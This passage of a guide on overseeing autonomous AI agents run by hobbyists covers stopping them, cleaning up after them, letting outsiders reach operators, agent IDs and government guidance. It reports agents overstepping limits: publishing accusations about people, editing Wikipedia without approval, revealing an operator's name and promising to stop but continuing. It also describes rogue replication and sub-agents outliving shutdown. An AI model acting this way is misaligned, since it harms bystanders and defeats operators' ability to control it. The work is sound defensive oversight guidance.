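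Within each tier, Reid and colleagues trace how a condition of the set-up leads to a particular failure, and they classify remedies by function. For example, when agents can create other agents, a sub-agent can outlive its supervisor. Recursive shutdown is a prevention control. Limits on the lifespan and number of sub-agents are recovery controls, which reduce the harm if the shutdown signal never arrives. Both depend on foundational controls, such as records of which agent started which. Assurance activities test whether the other controls work.

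A private operator can be in the first and third tiers at once. The operator alone governs the agent's sub-agents, but the agent enters an open environment as soon as it asks a stranger's agent to do something. The operator's stop signal won't reach the stranger's agent, so the operator has to write to the person running it, if they can be found. Reid and colleagues write for organisations and don't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. Their framework is still useful to a hobbyist because it separates what the operator can stop alone from what needs somebody else's help.

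The extreme case is *rogue replication*, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Reid and colleagues place this at the limit of what an agent's deployer can address. They suggest capping resources and spending, and using a model that lacks the capabilities needed to replicate this way. An operator who doesn't want the agent to copy itself or add machines can at least withhold the credentials for renting them.

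### What the agent leaves behind

After the operator stops an agent, its posts stay online, its requests stay open and its subscriptions keep renewing. The operator started the agent and is often the only person who can change what it published, so cleaning up is part of the shutdown and shouldn't wait until someone else notices a problem and asks.

Much of what an agent has done lies beyond the operator's control. Reid and colleagues use the term "cross-boundary irreversibility" for commitments and data that have passed to another organisation and that the sender can't take back alone. Undoing them takes cooperation, a contractual dispute or court action, all far slower than the agent was. The operator should therefore contact the people affected on the same day, before working through everything else.

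The operator should first deal with any false or private text the agent has published about a person. The operator can take it down quickly, but if others have already linked to it, a short correction at the same address will reach readers who would otherwise find an empty page. It's best to ask the person affected which they prefer. Shambaugh wanted GitHub to preserve MJ Rathbun's account as a public record, whereas somebody whose home address an agent has posted will want it removed. Either way, the operator should keep a private copy in case of a dispute about what the agent wrote.

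Requests that the agent leaves open take up other people's time. A maintainer may spend an hour reviewing a code submission without knowing that nobody will answer questions about it. The operator should close each request with a line of explanation or take it over personally. The same applies to bookings, support tickets and emails that invited a reply. Somebody should also read the agent's mailbox for a few weeks after it is shut down.

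The operator has to cancel each subscription, rented machine and web address with its seller, since blocking the card stops the payments but may not end the contract. The operator should keep accounts open until all the corrections are finished, under a new password that the agent never had. Deleting an account too early may leave its posts online with nobody able to edit them. The operator can delete the rented server after checking the copies of its files. Switching it off isn't always enough, because some hosts charge for a server until the customer deletes it.

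The operator, not the agent, should do the cleanup. Ash failed to delete a single email, and Andrew's agent couldn't restore a gym booking. Working through the log by hand is slower, but it also lets the operator find actions nobody has complained about.

An operator who restarts an agent with its saved memory or files may revive an old mistake, even after correcting it in the chat. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, then created an empty file whose name made it look like the missing list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

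The operator should therefore store the archive where no agent can read it. The archive will also contain other people's messages and perhaps their personal details, so the operator shouldn't keep it forever. A fixed deletion date is a fair compromise, with an extension if a complaint is still open.

### When the operator can't act

An alert that rings even in silent mode can wake a sleeping operator, but a second person is needed in case the operator falls ill or dies. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers in an organisation need the authority to stop an agent, pause its work, revoke its tools and roll back staged actions, because otherwise they can approve but can't meaningfully intervene.

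A private operator's deputy needs much less. They need one reliable way to cut the agent off, such as a limited login to the host's control panel or a key to the operator's home. This method shouldn't depend on the agent's chat. The deputy doesn't need the operator's email password and shouldn't be able to restart the agent. One page of instructions is enough if it explains what the agent does, how to cut it off, how to check that this worked, and whom to tell.

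The operator also has to promise not to mind false alarms. A friend who fears ruining an important project will hesitate to switch the agent off, although stopping a typical hobby agent unnecessarily loses only an evening's work. If a sudden stop could hurt somebody, the page should explain how to stop the agent safely.

A deputy who can only turn off the server can't revoke keys or correct posts, so if the operator dies or is ill for a long time, somebody will eventually need access to the accounts. Some password managers let a chosen person request access, which is granted after a waiting period unless the owner objects. A wait of several days is too long in an emergency but works well for a death or long illness. Without such an arrangement, relatives may have to prove their authority to each service separately. They also need to know that the agent exists, so the operator can leave a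 note about it with their will or other important papers.

The deputy may also be ill or fail to notice the problem. A lease would then end the run without action from the operator or the deputy. The host could also suspend the server, but only after learning of the problem.

### Testing the stop before launch

An operator can test most of this in an evening, before giving the agent its real accounts. A harmless task is enough. The agent writes the time to a private web page once a minute, and a sub-agent does the same on a second page. The last entry on each page shows when the activity really ended. The operator can then try the following:

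- stop the agent in the middle of a task, using a phone on mobile data away from home
- stop the main agent while the sub-agent is busy, and watch the second page
- carry out the full shutdown, reboot the machine and wait for longer than the heartbeat interval
- revoke a key and try to use it from another computer
- have the deputy cut the agent off with only the page of instructions

The longer a stop takes, the more harm the agent can do before it halts. The number of further actions is roughly the agent's actions per minute multiplied by the minutes the stop takes, so an agent that takes four actions a minute will take about 20 more during a five-minute stop. That hardly matters if it is writing private drafts, but it is far too many if it is deleting files or posting publicly. An operator who can't make the stop faster should slow the agent down or remove its ability to take the harmful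 actions.

Yue's agent followed her instruction for weeks on a small test inbox but failed to on a large one, so the operator should also test the stop under harder conditions, late in a long session with a full mailbox and several tasks waiting. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as unavailable sub-agents and late responses. A hobbyist can imitate this by disconnecting the network for a few minutes while the agent is delegating work.

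The operator needs to repeat the tests after any major update to the framework, since a new version may change how the agent starts or stops. If the deputy can't complete them with the instructions alone, the operator should rewrite the instructions and test again before giving the agent access to anything important.

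## How outsiders can reach the operator or have the agent stopped

Someone harmed by an agent cannot log in to its server and usually does not know who runs it. Suppose an account on a discussion site posts an accusation at four in the morning that a freelance translator sells machine translations as her own work, then emails it to two of her clients. She suspects the account is run by an agent. She wants the post removed, the agent stopped before it writes to a third client, and an explanation from whoever is responsible.

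She may get all three within an hour if the operator has prepared for this. Otherwise she has to go through several companies, each of which has part of the information she needs and usually won't share it.

### What the operator can set up beforehand

An outsider could skip most of the search for the operator if the account's profile included a notice that the account is automated and an address that a person reads. If the agent sends email, the notice and address belong in every message as well, since recipients may never see the profile.

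Wikipedia's bot policy similarly requires a conventional bot to have a separate account with a name that makes clear it is automated. The account's page must identify the operator's account, describe the bot's tasks and state how often it runs. The operator must repair any damage the bot does and answer questions promptly and civilly, or make sure somebody else does. Email can supplement the public discussion page but can't replace it, partly because emailing may reveal who the complainant is.

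The policy also tells operators not to answer messages about a bot from the bot's own account. This makes even more sense for an agent, which can apologize fluently and promise to stop, then carry on, as Ash did. The translator needs to know that a person has read her complaint.

A private operator can create an email address just for complaints, which doesn't have to contain the operator's name. The agent can't read the messages sent there, and each one sets off an alert on the operator's phone. The deputy should receive them too. Checking the inbox once a day is too slow, because the agent could write to all the translator's clients before the next check.

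To limit the harm in the meantime, the operator can set the agent to pause its public actions whenever a message arrives at the address, until a person has reviewed it. Pranksters could abuse this feature, but a needless pause does little harm to most hobby projects. Wikipedia's bot policy suggests a similar safeguard, a page that other editors can change and that the bot checks before it acts. Many bots have such a stop button, which the policy encourages but doesn't require, because administrators can always block the account. For an AI agent, a small separate program should check the page for one fixed word. The model shouldn't read the page, since anyone could write instructions there.

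### The rules of the sites an agent enters

A label doesn't give an agent permission to be on a site. Matplotlib, the project that MJ Rathbun approached, requires a human in the loop for contributions, and its maintainers expect agents to read the public guidelines before starting work. JupyterHub, which makes software for shared coding notebooks, asks in its *Generative AI/LLM Contribution Policy* that every contribution come from a human who takes responsibility for it. Under SciActive's *Human Contribution Policy*, whoever started an agent counts as the contributor of anything it submits, even if that person never appears. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, bans all contributions by agents in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*.

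Because the rules differ this much, the operator should read them before the run and list the permitted sites in the plan. An agent that finds new projects by itself will eventually enter one whose maintainers don't want it there.

Some operators know the rules but assume that their agents are exempt. Volunteers run Libera.Chat, a network of public chat channels. They already forbid bots to join a channel without permission from that channel's operators, and they assume that a language model may take any action its software allows. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) reports that people kept connecting OpenClaw and Hermes agents anyway, and that several wrote in to suggest that their software was exempt. Those at the meeting confirmed that software which can in theory "wander" should stay banned. They chose not to name examples in the policy because they expected that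 agents and their operators would read the list, see that they weren't on it, and ignore the rest.

Libera.Chat also plans a "bot mode" that would tag every message from an automated account. Participants at the meeting favoured requiring it for bots that send text from language models, but postponed the decision to January 2027 while they considered whether to require it for all bots.

Wikipedia goes further and requires approval in advance. The operator describes exactly what the bot will do, other editors comment, and a group of experienced volunteers usually allows a short, supervised trial before deciding. A completely new task usually needs a new request. Approval lapses, after a week's notice, if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. An agent that writes articles would now have little chance of approval, because editors decided in March 2026 that text generated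 by language models may not go into new or existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

That same month, Wikipedia's volunteers had dealt with Tom, the agent that blogged about being blocked, whose operator had not asked for approval. *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes how Tom's account, also called TomWikiAssist, had created several articles before volunteers recognised the style. The agent added "This account is operated by an AI agent" to its profile only after they flagged it. An editor blocked it. Others then asked who ran it and whether a person stood behind it, and the agent's post *The Interrogation* (2026) takes its title from those questions. Gizmodo reports that, by the agent's own account, it had instructions to edit Wikipedia but chose its own articles and made changes without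 human approval.

When asked about its purpose, the agent also volunteered the full name of its alleged operator. Editors couldn't tell at the time whether the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing anyone's real identity. The operator's name was now public, but the editors still had no reliable way to reach a person. A contact address on the profile from the start would have been better for both the operator and the editors. An operator who wants to stay anonymous should also keep their name out of the agent's files, because the agent may reveal it even when instructed not to.

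### From the account to the platform

The discussion site where the translator found the accusation has no such address on the account's profile. Her options look roughly like this:

| Step | What she can see | Whom she can ask | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Its name, posts and times | The operator, if there is an address | Stop the agent and correct the post |
| Platform | Its rules and complaint form | The moderators | Remove the post, block the account |
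| Host | A numerical address, in some cases | The company's abuse desk | Warn the customer, suspend the server |
| Model supplier | Usually nothing | The company's report form | Search its records, refuse further calls |
| Operator | A name, if somebody discloses it | A court or the police | Order disclosure or investigate |

An outsider should write to everyone she can identify at the same time. If four parties each take two days to respond, contacting them one after another takes eight days, during which an agent on a 30-minute heartbeat wakes 384 times. Contacting them together reduces this to two days and 96 wakes.

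An outsider's first evidence is the account's history. Posts at regular intervals through the night suggest a scheduler, as they did for the MJ Rathbun account, but they don't identify the operator. The outsider should save copies of the posts with their exact times before complaining, because the operator may delete everything.

The platform has more information, such as the account's email address and the IP address it connects from, but will probably use it without showing it to her. Even Wikipedia, which does most of its work in public, keeps such data from most readers. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) explains that people with access may use the IP addresses behind temporary accounts only to deal with vandalism, harassment, spam and other violations.

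Even a platform that looks up the address may learn little about who runs the agent. According to The Wikipedian, a second suspected agent on Wikipedia, HermeneuticMind, connected through residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home connections. Blocking the account worked, but anyone who traced the address might have accused a household that knew nothing about the agent.

#### What European law adds

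In the European Union, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires every hosting service, including discussion sites and companies that rent out servers, to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The person reporting it must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address, provide their name and email address, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. The service must acknowledge the report and decide on it in a timely and careful way, though the Act sets no limit in hours. It must then tell the person the result and how to challenge it.

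Liability gives a hosting service a reason to act. Under Article 6, it isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. A report counts as knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This standard is hard for the translator to meet because the moderators can't tell whether she used a machine, so she should attach whatever shows the accusation is false, such as drafts or a letter from a client.

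Much of the trouble agents cause isn't illegal, so a maintainer who spends an evening reviewing worthless code submissions has nothing to report under Article 16 and has to rely on the site's own rules. The Act also doesn't entitle a complainant to the operator's name. She would normally need a court or another authority to get it.

If the platform removes the post, Article 17 generally requires it to send the account holder its reasons. When an agent runs the account, that message may go to a mailbox that only the agent reads. The operator then doesn't learn of the removal, and the agent may treat it as an obstacle and post the text somewhere else. Operators should register accounts with an email address they read themselves.

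### From the platform to the host

The company hosting the agent could stop it entirely, but the translator would first have to find out which company that is. If the agent runs its own website, she can use a free lookup service to find the site's numerical address and the company that holds it, often with a contact for complaints. If the site is behind a delivery network such as Cloudflare, the lookup will show the network instead of the host. The hidden technical lines at the top of an email sometimes contain the address of the agent's server, but if the agent uses a large mail service, they identify only that service. If the agent acts entirely through accounts on other people's sites, she won't see an address.

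*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the external technical systems that agents may need, warns that IP addresses are an unreliable way to identify agents, since they can change and several users may share one. A complaint that cites an IP address should therefore also give the time to the second and the time zone.

Hosting companies' contracts give them wide powers over customers' servers. The July 2021 version of Amazon's acceptable-use policy for its cloud forbids customers to violate other people's rights, attack networks or send mass unsolicited email, and it lets Amazon disable whatever breaks the rules. Amazon's customer agreement also lets Amazon immediately suspend a customer whose use endangers a third party's security. Hetzner, a German host, usually forwards a complaint to the customer with a deadline for an answer and can block the server if the customer doesn't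 reply. These rules cover what a server does, whether or not anyone is watching it.

A host can see a server's traffic but not the purpose behind it. A scan like the one in the DN42 case stands out because a single server contacts thousands of machines. The agent that wrote about the translator may have sent only one encrypted request to a discussion site, which would look the same as a person's ordinary post. The translator can expect a host to recognise a flood of spam from its own records, but to judge a defamatory post it has only her word and the text.

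The Digital Services Act helps less at this step. A company that rents out servers must accept reports too, but a report must identify a specific item that the company stores. An accusation on a blog hosted on the agent's server meets this requirement. If the agent posts the accusation on another platform, that platform stores it, and the host has only the agent's software. The host may still suspend the customer under its contract, but Article 16 does not clearly require it to.

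The host may not know who its customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep details such as names, means of payment and IP addresses. The proposal targeted foreign hackers and foreigners who train powerful AI models. By mid-2025 it had not become a final rule, and President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. A final rule would do little for the translator, because the records would be for the government's use and the checks would mostly leave out American customers, so an American hobbyist could still rent servers with a prepaid card.

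### The model supplier

A supplier could cut the agent off from its model, but outsiders can rarely tell which supplier to ask. TomWikiAssist disclosed that it ran on Claude, but most posts don't include this information. Even a good guess is unreliable if the operator switches between suppliers, as MJ Rathbun's did.

If the translator guesses the right supplier, it may be able to search its records for the text of the accusation, if it still has them. The rules would support her complaint, since OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit harassment and defamation, and Anthropic's also prohibit harassment. But the supplier would have to find one conversation among an enormous number, and it may have promised the customer involved not to keep logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that suppliers increasingly offer businesses such promises,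 and that one person can build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which seems significant by itself.

TomWikiAssist stopped responding after a Wikipedia editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in systems based on Claude. When another editor tried this about a week later, it didn't work, and the agent tried to file a complaint about that editor's conduct. According to The Wikipedian, that editor searched the history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

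The string is a poor public off-switch because it works only on one company's models, the operator can filter it out, and it affects bystanders. Shambaugh found that chatbots often broke off when asked to research the MJ Rathbun dispute. Readers suggested that people had posted the string all over the agent's pages, where other people's programs read it.

### Identifiers that travel with the agent

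All these steps are slow because each company knows the agent under a different name. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an ID that it presents wherever it goes. The ID includes a string unique to that copy and can contain or link to other facts, such as who runs the copy, its previous incidents, and which agents created it or were created by it.

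One of their scenarios, based on an idea of Zittrain's, resembles the translator's problem. A user's agent, which collects recommendations from many sites, malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums without the user noticing. Each forum can block the agent, but it can still spam the others, and nobody can see that the complaints concern the same agent. With IDs, the forums all report the same string to the company that runs the agent. After seeing several reports about one agent, the company investigates and can shut it down and tell the user. In the translator's case, IDs could let the discussion site and the email service establish that they were dealing with the same agent, even if neither knew the operator's name.

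The scheme has to withstand forgery, because somebody could alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a respectable company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures help against invented IDs, and existing methods for tying a record to a particular piece of content might help against genuine IDs attached to the wrong agent. Chan and colleagues warn that too much trust in a weak system could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

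A bigger problem for OpenClaw is that the scheme relies on a company to run the agent and issue the ID. When a hobbyist's agent posts to a forum, the request comes from the hobbyist's machine, so the model supplier can't add an ID to it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that let browsers verify websites. The framework could then request an ID when the operator installs it. An operator with bad intentions would remove the ID, but MJ Rathbun's operator might well have left the default on.

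Sites could encourage operators to identify their agents by restricting access for agents without identifiers, as *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests milder limits, such as slower service, while IDs are still experimental. An agent can avoid either kind of limit by using the ordinary website as a person would. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, notes that some agents sign their requests while others may look exactly like the customer. It recommends checking a signature when there is one and, in every case, limiting the action, for example with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation or a way to undo it. A discussion site could apply this by holding a new account's first posts about named people until a moderator has read them.

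No common system for identifying AI agents exists yet. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that several groups discussed the question at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan thinks most of the problems are old ones about identity and delegation that nobody had properly solved before agents arrived. The US government also has no unified way to establish the identity of agents across its own agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

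### Reachable without being public

After the MJ Rathbun affair, Shambaugh called for rules that would let people trace agents to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. Such rules need not make every operator's name public. An operator may be using an agent to collect evidence against an employer, or may have a violent former partner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists threats to personal safety, discouragement of whistleblowers and less expression of new ideas among the drawbacks of reduced anonymity.

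*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes *identity binding*, which means verifying who somebody is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be visible to everyone. A witness can report a car by its number plate without seeing the register that connects the plate to a driver. For agents, a trusted intermediary could hold the name, pass on complaints and disclose the name only when the law requires it. The paper leaves open who could demand disclosure and on what grounds, which would probably be the most disputed questions. If the bar is too low, a company could unmask its critics by calling their agents a nuisance, but if it is too high, someone harmed by an agent would have to pay for a lawsuit before learning whom to sue.

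A register of operators would also attract thieves and governments. Even an anonymous ID can identify its user if enough activity accumulates under it. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across the web, and add that advertisers or political campaigns could use persistent IDs to target particular people's agents. A new ID for each experiment would reduce the risk, provided the intermediary could still link it to earlier complaints.

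In a public appeal, Shambaugh proposed a simpler method that needed no register. MJ Rathbun's operator could write anonymously and prove control of the agent by including a unique key in the message, then posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts. A match shows that the writer controls the account without revealing who the writer is. The translator could ask anyone who answers her complaint for the same proof, to avoid negotiating with an impostor. But an agent with access to a mailbox could also post the key, so a match doesn't prove that the writer is a person.

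A person harmed by an agent's post first needs someone who can stop the agent and correct the post, and an anonymous operator who reads complaints can do both. She needs the operator's name later, if she wants compensation or the operator ignores her. An operator who monitors a contact address can therefore reasonably stay anonymous to the public, but this becomes harder to justify with each day that a serious complaint goes unanswered.

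### Whether hosts should have to do more

If the operator runs a downloaded model at home, the translator has no hosting company or model supplier to contact. She can still ask the discussion site and the email service to close the agent's accounts. The operator's internet provider can also share information about its users in a criminal investigation, which may eventually identify the operator but won't stop the agent right away.

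Stronger duties for hosts would thus not reach the agents that are hardest to stop. They could still help with rented servers, but the case for them depends on the specific duty.

Requiring hosts to look for harmful agents is probably a mistake. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that companies supplying computing power might identify very large deployments and ask for proof of safeguards. A single hobbyist's agent uses too little computing power to be noticed that way, so a host would have to inspect what its customers do. Chan and colleagues point out that because a handful of companies dominate this market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Hosts would also suspend many innocent customers. Suppose 100 of a host's 100,000 customers run harmful agents, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The host would suspend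 999 innocent customers along with the 90.

If hosts verified every customer's identity, operators would be easier to find after serious harm. But hosts would also hold another store of documents that could be stolen, and verification would not make a careless operator careful. It would not have led MJ Rathbun's operator to switch the agent off any sooner.

There is a stronger case for requiring hosts to respond quickly to complaints, although this costs money. If a server brings in $5 a month and an employee paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes on a complaint, the month's revenue is gone. Hosts will be tempted to automate their response, either by ignoring complaints or by suspending every customer who receives one. Automatic suspension would let anyone take down a rival's website with a false report. It would also cut off anything else on the server, which may include a customer's online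 shop or family photographs.

Under a fairer procedure, the host would forward the complaint at once and set a short deadline, perhaps a few hours if the agent is still contacting people. If nobody answers, the host would block the server's outgoing connections, keep the disk intact, and restore the connections when a person explains what happened. This stops the agent from contacting anyone while preserving its logs, and an innocent customer loses a few hours of service. It also tests fairly directly for an orphaned agent, as long as the host asks for the reply through its own control panel, which the agent should not have the password for.

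## What official guidance asks, and how far it fits a private operator

Since OpenClaw appeared, several governments have published advice on running agents. Much of it recommends safeguards that the cases above also support, such as narrow permissions, approval for irreversible actions and a log that the agent can't edit. But the advice is mostly meant for organisations, which can have a security team and somebody on duty at night.

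### The six-agency guidance

The fullest security text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with two American agencies and the cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It came out on 1 May 2026, according to the New Zealand announcement, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It is not binding, and in a closing disclaimer the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

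Their main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that an organisation consider dropping a repetitive, low-value process before automating it. Reading public code and drafting small fixes would probably count as low-risk, non-sensitive work, but publishing essays about named people would not.

One of their examples is an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to give that order. A hobbyist's agent that reads comments from strangers has the same weakness.

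The six agencies want autonomy to grow in phases, with more access once people understand the agent's limits and less after a failure. An uncertain agent should stop and escalate to a human reviewer. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An instruction such as "ask me if anything looks risky" does not meet this last requirement, because it lets the model decide what looks risky.

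They also recommend continuous monitoring of tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, and credentials that expire when the job is complete. They advise limits on resource use that interrupt long-running tasks. This is the closest they come to a time limit, and they don't say how long a task may run. It also doesn't cover the typical persistent agent. An agent that wakes every half hour, works for two minutes and goes idle again may never have a long-running task, even if it runs for a year.

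### Singapore's framework, case study and advisory

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. It is also voluntary guidance for organisations. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and what end users need to know. It is easier to apply than the six-agency text because it includes companies' accounts of what they did.

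Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

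A private operator with no staff can ask the same three questions. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, the answers would differ between small code submissions, which maintainers can reject, and blog posts about named people, which need approval.

IMDA also recommends limiting authority to a set time or session, and denying actions by default when human supervisors can't be reached. The second rule suits a lone operator particularly well, since they can't be reached while they sleep.

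IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study dated 14 May, is the text closest to a hobbyist's situation. It draws on the experience of Singapore's government technologists and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA wants the kill switch, the rules for outgoing traffic and the logging to run in a separate layer that the agent can't access or change. The case study also notes that OpenClaw by default keeps its log in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. An operator who hurriedly reboots a misbehaving server may therefore erase the best record of what the agent did.

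The case study does not specify the length of the "extended periods" for which operators should not leave an agent unsupervised. IMDA asks only for "appropriate oversight, monitoring or time-bound operations" in such cases. Because of the "or", an operator who monitors the agent but never sets an end date could reasonably claim to follow this advice.

IMDA distinguishes between personal experimentation, internal company use and public-facing deployments, and says each carries different risks. But a personal experiment can also be public-facing. MJ Rathbun was one person's experiment, and nearly everything it produced went straight to the public.

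Two weeks later Singapore's Cyber Security Agency turned the case study into two short lists. In CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), the list for individuals has six items:

- keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data
- run it under an account with few privileges
- keep passwords, financial records and personal information out of its reach
- install add-ons only from trusted sources
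- identify the points at which a person must approve an action
- update the software promptly and change its credentials regularly

CSA says its advice is not exhaustive. Logging, tests before launch and separate credentials for the agent appear only in the list for organisations, although one person can do all three. The warning about extended periods is in neither list.

Five of the six items mainly protect the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator had already followed the spirit of at least two of them by using an isolated machine and keeping personal data off it. Only the approval item could have kept the article offline, so someone could carefully follow most of the list and still expose strangers to the same harm.

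### American and Chinese advice

NIST, the US standards institute, is still working on much of its guidance for agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to select security controls from its general catalogue for particular kinds of AI. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST began consulting on the project in August 2025, and in October 2026 it still listed the single-agent version, the one closest to a hobbyist's set-up, as a proposed use case.

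NIST's work on how agents identify themselves is also unfinished. The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper on the subject and separate listening sessions for financial services, health care and education. By late October, a NIST blog series on agent identity had reached its second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A draft classification of attacks on agents is open for comment until 18 December 2026. Its intended audience includes individuals who deploy AI systems (NIST, 2026), but it does not cover what an agent may do to a bystander.

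NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the finished American text. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, and the three agencies add that these "may also apply to deployers". Most of the practices cover familiar topics, such as monitoring, evidence and shutdown. The practices also include verifying and strengthening containment before letting the agent resume, and coordinating with affected parties. Neither the six agencies nor Singapore sets out coordination with outsiders.

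Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices still leave victims exposed. The definition of an incident partly supports this. NIST, NSA and CISA count an event as a control incident if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's own policies, controls or security measures. Under this definition, an operator who sets few rules will have few incidents. MJ Rathbun had hardly any rules to break, so it is debatable whether its article would have counted.

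Chinese officials addressed private users earlier and more directly. On 11 March 2026 a platform run by the industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reported. The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), lists individuals among its users and includes a scenario on personal assistants. Under the guidance, users should require a second confirmation or human approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. They should also leave detailed logging on and, if anything looks suspicious, disconnect the Gateway at once and reset their passwords.

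This is good advice for one person, and it is short enough to remember. Taken literally, the rule about sending data would cover a public post, though the ministry seems to have had leaks in mind. The advice doesn't limit how long an agent can run.

China's national emergency response centre for computer networks and an industry association issued further guidelines on 22 March. According to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), they advise individuals to use a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. They also ask cloud companies to assess security and strengthen the basic protection of the servers they rent out, which would give some protection even to customers who haven't read the guidelines.

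### One person with one rented server

The table sorts the main recommendations of the six agencies and Singapore by how well they fit one person who rents one server and runs one OpenClaw agent on it, using a hosted model.

| Recommendation | Fit | What one person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk tasks | As written | Count risks to other people as well as to oneself |
| Give the agent the least access it needs | As written | Use a limited account and only the files and services the task requires |
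| Keep the agent away from personal data | As written | Keep personal files and accounts off the rented server |
| Keep logs in a lasting place | As written | Change the default folder and send a copy elsewhere |
| Attempt forbidden actions before launch | As written | Ask the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read |
| Install updates promptly | As written | Update between runs, then test the stop again |
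| Increase autonomy in phases | Simpler form | Start with drafts only, then allow one project, then others |
| Stop and escalate when uncertain | Simpler form | Hold the action in a queue until the operator is awake |
| Use credentials that expire with the job | Simpler form | Set expiry dates where services offer them and cancel the other keys by hand |
| Interrupt long-running tasks | Simpler form | Set a time limit for each task and an end date for the whole run |
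| Send outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy | Simpler form | Allow only a few addresses in the host's firewall, which gives less control |
| Rebuild from a clean copy after a compromise | Simpler form | Set up a new server and read the memory files before restoring them |
| Monitor continuously, with human review | Needs staff | Stop the agent, or remove its public actions, when nobody is awake |
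| Commission regular outside reviews | Needs staff | Ask a friend to read the plan |
| Divide responsibility among several teams | Needs staff | Give a deputy the power to stop the agent |
| Verify every request through a central identity system | Needs systems | Give the agent its own accounts and keys |

Most of the technical advice applies to a private operator in some form, but the advice that depends on several people does not. In IMDA's example, leaders decide what agents may do, product teams build and monitor them, security specialists test them, and users report problems. A private operator does all four jobs, so nobody else is likely to notice a bad decision.

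The same difficulty affects residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. IMDA lets each organisation decide whether this risk is tolerable. A company that accepts it also imposes risks on outsiders, but several employees usually have to agree, and the company has a reputation and assets to lose. A hobbyist can accept the risk quickly and alone, even if most of it falls on people who have never heard of the agent.

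Unattended agents are hard to update promptly. According to IMDA, OpenClaw's developers had released over 100 updates by 27 April 2026, or roughly one every day or two since November. A Chinese college notice, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, counted at least 110 disclosed vulnerabilities at the end of February, and IMDA cites a tracker that had more than 400 by late April. The two counts may not use the same method, but an agent left alone for a month that spring almost certainly missed fixes for dozens of known flaws. The operator should also retest the stop after major updates, which is awkward in the middle of a run. Short runs solve both problems because the operator can update and test between them, so setting an end date improves security as well as reducing the danger of forgetting the agent.

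A private operator is better placed than a company in a few respects. IMDA warns of agent sprawl, in which an organisation creates agents faster than it can keep track of them. A person with one agent doesn't have this problem. Stopping is also less disruptive for a private operator. Stability Solutions, one of the companies in the framework, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions, so halting them all would presumably disrupt much of its work.

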